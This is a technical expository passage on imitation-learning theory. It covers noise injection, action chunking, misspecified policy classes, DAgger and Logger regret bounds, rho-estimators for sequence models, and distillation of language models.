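### Recordings that cover the neighbourhood of the path

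Theorem 5 of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to deterministic experts and ordinary behaviour cloning. The expert must keep the system stable, but the system need not be stable on its own. The expert's policy and the learned policy must both be smooth and bounded.

The theorem also requires the expert's states to be *well-spread* at every step after the first. This means that the states have a probability density, and that inside some convex region the logarithm of this density changes at a rate of at most $\ell$. The states may lie outside the region, or within a small margin of its edge, with probability at most $\kappa$. If the expert-distribution error is small enough, and in particular below $1/\ell$, then

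$$R_{\text{cost}}\ \le\ c\,H\,d\,\frac{C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\Big(R_{\text{expert}}+\sqrt{\kappa}\Big),\qquad c=d\,(8+16B^2+16\beta^2).$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the state, $B$ bounds the actions and $\beta$ limits the curvature of the policies.

The proof has three steps:

- Moving a state by a distance $\sigma$ changes the density by a factor of at most $e^{\ell\sigma}$. A policy that is accurate on the expert's states must therefore also be accurate, on average, on slightly shifted ones.
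- Because the policies are smooth, a small average error around a state implies a small worst-case error there. The curvature adds a term of order $\sigma^2$, which is much smaller than $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is small.
- The imitator is therefore close to the expert throughout a narrow tube around the expert's path. As long as the run stays in the tube, the imitator reacts almost as the expert would, and the stability of the expert's system keeps the run inside.

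In the challenging pair, the recordings left the imitator's slope across the line undetermined. Well-spread recordings determine it.

The bound grows linearly with the horizon, but its constants are large. With $d=2$, $B=\beta=C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is 640 per step, or 64,000 for a run of a hundred steps. The bound explains why the errors don't grow exponentially, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many demonstrations a robot needs.

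The assumptions are also in tension. When the expert and dynamics are deterministic, the states vary only because the starting states do, and a stabilising expert removes that variation. On the dished road, the expert halves every distance at each step, so $\ell$ doubles. After twenty steps, $\ell$ is about a million times larger, and the expert-distribution error has to be correspondingly smaller. In the challenging pair, either expert brings every run onto the line in one step, so the states have no density. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge the tension and say it should be enough for the states from all steps together to be well-spread, or for the expert to label states from a wider distribution. They leave the details of the second option to later work.

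### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Instead of hoping that the expert wanders, one can push it off its path. Maran and colleagues analyse the case where both the expert and the imitator always act with random noise added. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, their bound becomes

$$J(\pi^*_\sigma)-J(\hat\pi_\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{Q_{\max}}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\ \mathbb E_{\pi^*_\sigma}\big\|\hat\pi(x)-\pi^*(x)\big\|,$$

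where the subscript marks the noisy versions and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest future reward in absolute value. Neither the dynamics nor the policies have to be smooth. A slight shift of a wide normal distribution changes the probability of any event only slightly, so the average future reward changes smoothly with the intended action even where the reward itself jumps.

The noisy imitator is still a simple policy, because its noise does not depend on the state. It avoids the exponential lower bound because the expert was noisy too, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. However, the bound compares the imitator with the noisy expert, which may perform worse than the clean one. Maran and colleagues tested how much noise lowers the expert's performance, using three training algorithms on three simulated tasks (a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker). In at least seven of the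 nine cases, even strong noise did little harm.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang and colleagues add noise only while collecting the data. In some of the recordings, the system executes the expert's chosen action plus a random vector of length at most $\sigma$, but the recording contains the action without the noise. The other recordings are of runs without added noise. The learner then fits one policy to all the recordings, and this policy runs without noise.

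On the dished road, A and B are both off by one centimetre in clean recordings. With noise of up to ten centimetres per step, the expert's position varies with a standard deviation of 6.7 centimetres. A's root-mean-square error is still one centimetre, but B's rises to 4.1 because B steers the wrong way whenever the car is off-centre. The difference now shows up in held-back recordings, but only because the noise is large enough. With noise of up to one centimetre per step, B's error would be only 1.08 centimetres.

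For half clean and half noisy runs, Theorem 2 in the paper gives

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min\big\{1,\ \|\hat x_t-x_t^*\|^2+\|\hat u_t-u_t^*\|^2\big\}\ \le\ K\,\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\ \mathbb E_{\text{mix}}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The left side is the same measure as in the theorem on chunking. The expectation on the right is over the mixture of clean and noisy runs. The expert must keep the system stable, the dynamics and policies must be smooth, and $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The constant $K$ does not depend on the horizon.

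A more detailed version of the bound treats clean and noisy runs separately. Its main term is the error on clean runs, with no factor of $H$. The noisy runs contribute only through the probability that the imitator's error on them exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma$, so once errors that large are rare, more noisy runs help little.

The effect is clearest in the basic form of Theorem 4's unstable family. There, the expert cancels an unknown rotation $O_t$ at each step, and clean recordings show only $x_t=0$. With noise, the state is a random vector, and the recorded action shows how $O_t$ acts on it. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ noisy runs almost certainly determine all the rotations, so a proper learner can cancel them as the expert does.

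The recordings need to keep the expert's intended action, because with the noisy action the learner would have to average the noise out again. On HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 per component in a range from $-1$ to 1, training on the noisy actions failed badly, while training on the intended actions improved performance. The clean runs are also necessary, because noise moves the expert away from its usual path. In many dimensions, a random push almost never has a length near zero, so the noisy runs may never reach that path. The learner could then miss a bump in the expert's policy there, about $\sigma$ wide and with height of order $\sigma^2$, which would leave a squared error of order $\sigma^4$ however many noisy runs it has.

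Unlike Theorem 5, this result doesn't require the recordings to cover every direction. An imitator's mistakes affect the state only through its actions, and the noise enters the same way. To a first approximation, the noise therefore moves the state in the same directions that mistakes can, and moves it most in the directions where mistakes would grow most. Smoothness limits the effect of the much smaller errors in other directions.

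Zhang and colleagues also compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, which adjusts its noise to the errors of the current imitator. Both alternate between training a policy and collecting more data. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise improved performance significantly and did about as well as these methods with only one round of data collection. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART could do worse than noise injection, because DAgger collected expert labels in states that a poor policy had reached and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively.

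### Changing the data or changing the policy

An engineer can apply action chunking without new recordings, using an old dataset or even a trained network that already predicts several actions. But it relies on the system being stable on its own, and it delays the robot's reaction to anything unexpected. Noise injection works without that stability and lets the policy respond at every step.

The noise has to be added while the expert demonstrates, so someone has to record new demonstrations with equipment that can disturb the expert's commands and still store the originals. A disturbance that is harmless in simulation might break a part or spoil a delicate grasp on a real robot, and Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for very dexterous robots. Their theory also assumes smooth policies, which excludes some controllers that switch abruptly between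 actions.

For a robot arm with a good low-level controller and a large archive of clean demonstrations, chunking is therefore the cheaper first step. For a legged robot, or any system that falls over when left alone, the money is probably better spent on new demonstrations. The two can also work together. On tool_hang, noisy demonstrations further improved chunked policies trained on only 50 expert runs.

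## When the expert lies outside the policy class

The guarantees in the last section turn a good fit into good performance, so they help little when no policy in the class fits the expert well, which happens often. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand signals that a human driver obeys, and a humanoid robot can't move its joints quite as a person does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives such examples and points out that a better algorithm or more computation cannot remove the resulting error. Because the learner has to make some mistakes, its training should account for which ones do little harm. The expert's recordings contain little information about that, because the expert doesn't make those mistakes.

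### A bridge and a detour

Suppose a robot has to cross a river. At a fork it can take a narrow bridge, which is three steps long, or a detour, which carries a penalty of 3. At each step on the bridge, a gust comes from the left or the right with equal probability. The expert feels the gust, leans into it and crosses without penalty. The robot has no wind sensor, so its policy class contains only policies that ignore the wind. If it leans the wrong way once, it falls, which carries a penalty of 10 and ends the run.

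| | Policy that takes the bridge | Policy that takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong actions on the expert's states | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected cost when the policy runs | 8.75 | 3 |

On the expert's states, both policies lean the wrong way half the time, and the detour policy also takes the wrong turn at the fork. Behaviour cloning therefore chooses the bridge policy, however many recordings it has. But with that policy the robot has only a one-in-eight chance of crossing, so the detour policy performs better at deployment.

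Weighting each mistake by its cost doesn't help as long as the states are the expert's. A wrong lean costs 10 and the wrong turn costs 3, so the bridge policy scores 15 and the detour policy 18. The ranking changes only if we count the mistakes on the states that each policy reaches itself. The performance difference lemma, with the roles of expert and imitator exchanged, says that this count is exact:

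$$R_{\text{cost}}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[A^*(x_h,u_h)\big].$$

Here $A^*(x,u)$ is the extra cost of playing $u$ once in state $x$ and then letting the expert take over. The formula gives 8.75 for the bridge and 3 for the detour.

A learner can also fail when it has the dynamics but not the rewards. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe STILE, a proper learner that is given the distribution of states and actions each policy in the class would produce, and looks for the policy whose distribution is closest to the expert's. Its loss of reward is at most a constant times the smallest such distance in the class, plus a sampling error. In the river problem, the bridge policy is at a distance of about 1.06 from the expert and the detour policy is at 2, the maximum. The bridge policy is therefore the better imitation, even though it is worse at crossing the river.

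Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also study inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner can practise in the environment. To save time, some methods start each practice run from a state in the expert's recordings. A robot that starts halfway across the bridge is practising in a place it will seldom reach. The researchers prove that it helps to add starting states that a good policy *in the class* would visit, which can come, for example, from recordings of imperfect robots.

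### Learning from the learner's own states

DAgger, which asks the expert about states that the learner itself has reached, works in rounds. In round $n$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_n$, runs it, and receives the expert's feedback on some of the states. The loss of any policy $\pi$ in that round is

$$F_n(\pi)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{x_h\sim\pi_n,\ u\sim\pi(x_h)}\big[A^*(x_h,u)\big].$$

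The states come from $\pi_n$, even when we evaluate a different policy $\pi$ on them. As in online forecasting, the learner's regret compares its total loss over $N$ rounds with that of the best fixed policy in the class $\Pi$:

$$\text{Reg}_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_n(\pi_n)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_n(\pi).$$

Regret is useful because $F_n(\pi_n)$ measures a policy on its own states, so $H\,F_n(\pi_n)$ is exactly its execution error. If the learner finally returns one of its $N$ policies at random, the expected execution error is therefore

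$$H\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}F_n(\pi)+\frac{\text{Reg}_N}{N}\Big).$$

The minimum measures how well the class can imitate the expert on the states the learner has collected, and it is zero if the expert belongs to the class. The last term goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows, if the regret grows more slowly than $N$. Ideally, a proper learner, which takes every $\pi_n$ from $\Pi$, would have such a guarantee.

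### Why every proper learner can have linear regret

Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that no proper learner has this guarantee in general when there are finitely many actions. Their counterexample has three states (a junction, a left branch and a right branch) and two actions, left and right. Each run begins at the junction, where the action determines which branch the system moves to and stays on until the end of the run. On either branch, playing the action with the same name as the branch incurs a loss of 1 per step, and playing the other action incurs no loss. Neither action incurs a loss at the junction.

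The expert goes left at the junction and then always plays right, so it incurs no cost. The class contains only two policies, "always left" and "always right". With $H=11$, each of them reaches the branch where its own action is costly and incurs a total cost of 10.

| Policy that runs in round $n$ | $F_n$(always left) | $F_n$(always right) |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10/11 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 10/11 |

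In each round, the policy the learner runs has a loss of $10/11$ and the other has none. After $N$ rounds, the learner's total loss is $10N/11$. The learner ran one of the two policies in at most half the rounds, so that policy's total loss in hindsight is at most $5N/11$. The regret is therefore at least $5N/11$, which grows in proportion to $N$. For a general horizon $H$, the bound is $N(H-1)/(2H)$. If the expert names only its preferred action, and every other action counts as an error of the same size, the bound is $N(H-2)/(2H)$.

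Choosing the policy at random doesn't help. In ordinary online prediction, randomizing protects the learner because its opponent has to fix the losses before seeing the random choice. Here the losses come from running the chosen policy, so they always count against it. Li and Zhang compare this to a 1966 theorem by Cover about an opponent who sees the learner's random choice before responding.

The result concerns regret, not the quality of the policy that a proper learner returns. Both policies in the class cost 10, so a proper learner in this example always returns the best policy available to it. "Always right" has no loss on the states that "always left" reaches, but that loss does not determine its cost when it runs. The general argument from low regret to a good policy fails for proper learners.

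Some of the difficulty comes from the policy class not being convex. Simchowitz and colleagues used convexity to show that proper learning loses nothing on the expert's states, and convexity also helps here. Earlier analyses of DAgger assumed that the loss is a convex function of the policy's parameters, which lets a proper learner keep its regret low by adjusting the parameters gradually. Li and Zhang object that this assumption rarely holds for discrete actions. For example, when a linear classifier chooses between left and right, a small change in its parameters can flip its action in some state, making the loss jump.

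### Logger: mixing policies state by state

Their remedy, Logger, fills the gaps by mixing policies. It assigns each policy $h$ in the class a weight $w_h$, with the weights adding up to 1. The mixed policy $\pi_w$ draws a new $h$ with these probabilities at every step and plays its action. In general $\pi_w$ does not belong to the class, so Logger is improper. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current mixed policy several times, and take a random state from each run.
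2. Ask the expert for feedback on these states.
3. Estimate from the feedback how large the loss of each policy $h$ in the class would have been on them.
4. Pass the estimates to an algorithm for online linear optimisation, which chooses the next weights.

A simple choice for the last step is Hedge, which makes the weight of each policy $h$ proportional to $e^{-\eta L_h}$, where $L_h$ is the policy's total estimated loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate.

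The reduction works because the loss of a mixed policy is a weighted sum:

$$F_n(\pi_w)=\sum_{h\in\Pi}w_h\,F_n(h).$$

The coefficients $F_n(h)$ depend on the weights the learner has just used, because those weights determine the states. But the coefficients are averages over all the coin tosses in a run, so they can't depend on how any particular toss came out. Hedge keeps its regret low even against an opponent who sees the weights before choosing the coefficients. Its regret is of order $\mu\sqrt{N\ln|\Pi|}$, where the *recoverability constant* $\mu$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a million policies and $\mu=1$, the regret is about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

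In the counterexample, suppose that "always left" has weight $p$. The mixed policy then ends up on the left branch with probability $p$, so the coefficients are $\tfrac{10}{11}p$ for "always left" and $\tfrac{10}{11}(1-p)$ for "always right". Whichever policy has more weight also has the larger loss, so Hedge moves weight away from it. The cost of running the mixture is

$$10\,\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big),$$

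which is 8.2 at $p=0.9$ and 5 at $p=0.5$. So the improper learner really does halve the cost here. It still falls well short of the expert, because no mixture of the two policies can tell the branches apart.

### Why one draw per run is not enough

The lower bound also covers a learner that draws one policy from the class at random and keeps it for the whole run. Each policy it could draw incurs a penalty of 10, so the average is also 10. Drawing a new policy at every step reduces the average to 5, because after entering a branch the mixed policy plays the penalty-free action half the time.

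Li and Zhang found this confusion in a 2017 proof by Sun and co-authors, whose algorithm draws one policy per run. The proof evaluates the mixture by averaging separately over the states it visits and the policies it might have drawn, which wrongly treats the two as independent. In the counterexample, half the runs are on each branch, and on either branch half the policies play the costly action, so this calculation gives a cost of 5. The true cost is 10, because a run on the left branch got there by following "always left" and will keep following it.

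The coin-tossing policy for the system with an unknown sign also made a new random draw at every step, but its tosses eventually removed the error. Here, each toss is as likely to be wrong as the last, and the policy gains by not repeating the same mistake at every step.

### What Logger needs and what it guarantees

Hedge stores a weight for every policy, which is impractical if the class consists of all decision trees of a certain size, for example. A version called Logger-M instead uses an ordinary classification routine that finds the policy in the class with the lowest total cost on a given set of examples. It adds randomly chosen costs on a few extra states, calls the routine, and repeats this with new random costs. It then mixes the resulting policies in equal parts. With only one call per round, Logger-M would return a single policy from the class, and the lower bound would apply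 again. Many calls approximate the weights that an algorithm like Hedge would compute.

The extra states must form a *separator*, meaning that any two policies in the class differ on at least one of them. Small separators are known for only a few kinds of policy class. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, remove this requirement. Their newer algorithm works for any policy class if the learner can sample states from a distribution that covers those its policies might visit. A simplified variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, doesn't need these samples. Both algorithms did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning on several simulated control tasks.

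Another version, Logger-ME, uses the fact that the losses change little from round to round if the weights change little. It uses an additional round of feedback to estimate the coming losses before it chooses its weights. This keeps its total regret below a constant, however many rounds there are. The table compares what each method needs to reduce the estimation error to $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants, logarithms, and the number of actions and separator states.

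| Method | Rounds | Expert labels | Labels for $H=100$, $\mu=5$, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logger-M | $\mu^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\mu^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 250,000 |
| Logger-ME | $\mu H^2/\varepsilon$ | $\mu^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 250,000 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |

With the same numbers, Logger-M takes 250,000 rounds and Logger-ME takes 50,000. Fewer rounds are convenient when a human expert prefers to label states in batches.

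These upper bounds leave out the error from misspecification. For behaviour cloning, the guarantee adds $H^2$ times the best error rate in the class on the expert's states. For Logger, it adds $\mu H$ times the best error rate in the class on the worst collection of states that mixed policies might visit. Logger's term has a smaller factor but may have a larger error rate. In the counterexample, "always right" differs from the expert on one of the expert's 11 states, which gives $11^2\cdot\tfrac1{11}=11$ for behaviour cloning. For Logger, the error rate is one half and $\mu=1$, which gives 5.5. Both values are close to the actual costs, 10 and 5.

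### A stricter regret that is hard to achieve

The regret above compares the learner with one fixed policy for all rounds. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best policy for each round separately:

$$\text{DReg}_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(F_n(\pi_n)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}F_n(\pi)\Big).$$

A learner with low dynamic regret would have a better guarantee, because the policy class would then have to fit the expert only on the states one policy visits at a time, not on a mixture of states from many policies.

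In the counterexample, the dynamic regret of a round is zero only at $p=0.5$. At any other value, one of the two policies would have done better than the mixture on the mixture's own states. The learner therefore has to find weights that are a best response to the states they produce, which resembles finding an equilibrium in a game. Li and Zhang make the connection exact by building the payoffs of an arbitrary two-player game into an imitation problem. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm using mixed policies can always achieve dynamic regret sublinear in $N$, unless every problem in the class PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in that class. This limit applies even to improper learners, but it concerns only computing time, and ordinary regret has no such obstacle.

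### Misspecified sequence models

If a class of language models contains the true distribution of texts, minimising log loss gives an error that need not grow with the length of the text, as described earlier. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it does not. They measure the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between distributions over whole sequences of $H$ tokens (words or parts of words), and look for the smallest factor $C$ with which a learner can guarantee

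$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\ \le\ C\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}.$$

For log loss, the factor can grow in proportion to $H$. A small example, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose that one prompt in 500 is unusual, and the class contains only two models:

- Model A is perfect on ordinary prompts. On unusual ones it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 1 per cent.
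- Model B is perfect on unusual prompts. On ordinary ones it gets the opening token wrong half the time and the rest right.

Model A is better, since it fails on 0.2 per cent of prompts and model B fails on about half. The squared distances, 0.004 for model A and 0.585 for model B, give the same ranking. But on an unusual prompt, model A incurs a log loss of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ for every token. With 100 tokens, its average loss per prompt is $0.002\times460\approx0.92$, compared with 0.69 for model B, so the learner chooses model B. With 10 tokens, model A's loss would be 0.09 and the learner would choose correctly. The choice depends on length because log loss adds a penalty for every token in a bad sequence, even though the whole sequence counts as only one failure.

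The $\rho$-estimator avoids this by comparing the models in pairs. It gives each recorded sequence a score between $-1$ and 1, based on the ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the whole sequence. It then returns the model whose worst average score against any rival is best. In the example, an unusual prompt can count against model A by at most 1, however long the text is, so model A wins. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this estimator keeps $C$ below a constant for all $H$. It is proper, because it returns a model from the class, and it needs no interaction. However, comparing every pair of models takes far too long for large classes.

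| Method | Proper | Factor $C$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | yes | order $H\ln W$, and larger if failures must be rare | fast for linear models |
| Log loss on several parts of the data, then the $\rho$-estimator to choose among the results | yes | order $H\ln W$ | fast for linear models |
| $\rho$-estimator on the whole class | yes | constant | impractical |
| ChunkKR | no | order $H/K$ | polynomial for fixed $K$, with two tokens |

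In the table, $W$ limits how many times more probable a token can be under the expert than under a model in the class. Without such a limit, log loss has no finite factor, since the loss is infinite if the model assigns probability zero to even one recorded token. If the learner has access to the expert's probabilities, as when a large model trains a small one, it can avoid this by blending the expert's probabilities with the model's during training. This method is also proper, since it returns the model itself rather than the blend.

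Rohatgi and colleagues show that no single-token loss can remove the factor $H$ for proper learners that build their model one position at a time, even if those learners know the expert's probabilities exactly. The result requires the learner to be proper, since an improper one could simply return the expert's probabilities. The proof uses a class whose best model is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the expert. With $H=20$ that is about one in a million, and twenty times as much is still tiny. The theorem therefore establishes the ratio, but it doesn't show that any text would be noticeably worse.

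Improper learning helps with the computation. ChunkKR divides the text into blocks of $K$ tokens and learns each block as a whole, which reduces the factor to order $H/K$. Within a block, it replaces the class with a larger space of functions in which the $\rho$-estimator's search becomes easy. The proper estimator already gets a constant factor from the data, so improper learning saves computation here, as Pitt and Valiant found for logical formulas. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can make $C$ grow more slowly than every power of $H$, but this does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$.

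### Small students and large teachers

After pretraining, a language model often learns from a stronger teacher model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student imitates a fixed set of the teacher's answers. In *on-policy distillation*, it generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. Neither method changes the student's architecture, so both are proper relative to the distributions that architecture can represent.

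Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compare supervised fine-tuning with distillation on an arithmetic puzzle and on mathematics problems. To make the expert realisable, they improved a base model by reinforcement learning and used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. Supervised fine-tuning fully recovered the teacher's performance, and distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the teacher came from outside the policy class, supervised fine-tuning fell well short of it, for example when a three-billion-parameter student learned from a much larger teacher that solved over 95 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems.

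They explain the shortfall with a lower bound that holds even for a single decision, where no errors can compound. Suppose that the teacher answers 99 per cent of the time with a short argument that the student can't produce, and 1 per cent of the time with a long calculation that it can. Only one recording in a hundred then shows the student something it can use. In general, let $C_e$ be the largest ratio between the probability of an answer under the best student and under the teacher. In this case it is 100. For any offline learner, there is a problem with this ratio where the expected loss of reward from $N$ recordings is at least of order

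$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{C_e\ln|\Pi|}{N}\Big\},$$

although the teacher and the best student both answer perfectly. The result has to be about proper learners. An improper learner could copy the teacher's short argument, which gets full marks. For a small network, being proper isn't a choice that an engineer could reverse by picking another algorithm.

In distillation, the student generates the answers, so it doesn't matter how often the teacher gives answers the student can use. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that, under suitable conditions, depends on the base model's probability of good answers instead of the teacher's. If the base model almost never produces a good answer, distillation will also need a great deal of data.

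The teacher's judgement also has to be useful to this particular student. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for an answer into a multiple $\alpha$ of the true reward, a remainder that reflects other preferences, and a part that depends only on the question. If the student scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could achieve, and its remainder is at most $\delta$ higher than the best student's, then its reward is at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below the best student's. For example, a teacher's preference for short answers does no harm if all the good answers the student can produce are long.

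They illustrate this with answers that are points in the plane and earn a reward of 1 if their vertical coordinate is at least zero. The teacher's answers are normally distributed around $(-2,2)$. A student whose mean can only move along the vertical line through $(0,0)$ settles at $(0,2)$ and succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. A student whose mean can only move along the rising diagonal settles at $(0,0)$ and succeeds half the time, although it could do better by moving up the diagonal, away from the teacher. The student's success therefore depends on the direction of the misspecification. Supervised fine-tuning with unlimited data would settle at the same two points, so the example doesn't show an advantage for distillation.

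This is compatible with the result of Rohatgi and colleagues that an offline proper learner can come nearly as close to the expert as the class allows. A guarantee based on distance has to hold for every possible reward, so it can be very loose for the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a large reasoning model with a smaller model trained on its answers. On competition mathematics, the lengths of their answers alone implied a total variation distance of at least 30 per cent between the models, but their success rates differed by only 5.5 percentage points. As with the river, the policy nearest to the expert may not be the best one to run.

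In a last experiment, Zhang and colleagues distilled two teachers of equal size into the same student. One raised the student's score on competition problems from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, the other only to 27.1 per cent. Their estimate of the bound $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ was smaller for the better teacher at every $\varepsilon$ they tried. But they computed the estimate from checkpoints of the same training runs, so it explains the difference and cannot yet be used to choose a teacher in advance.
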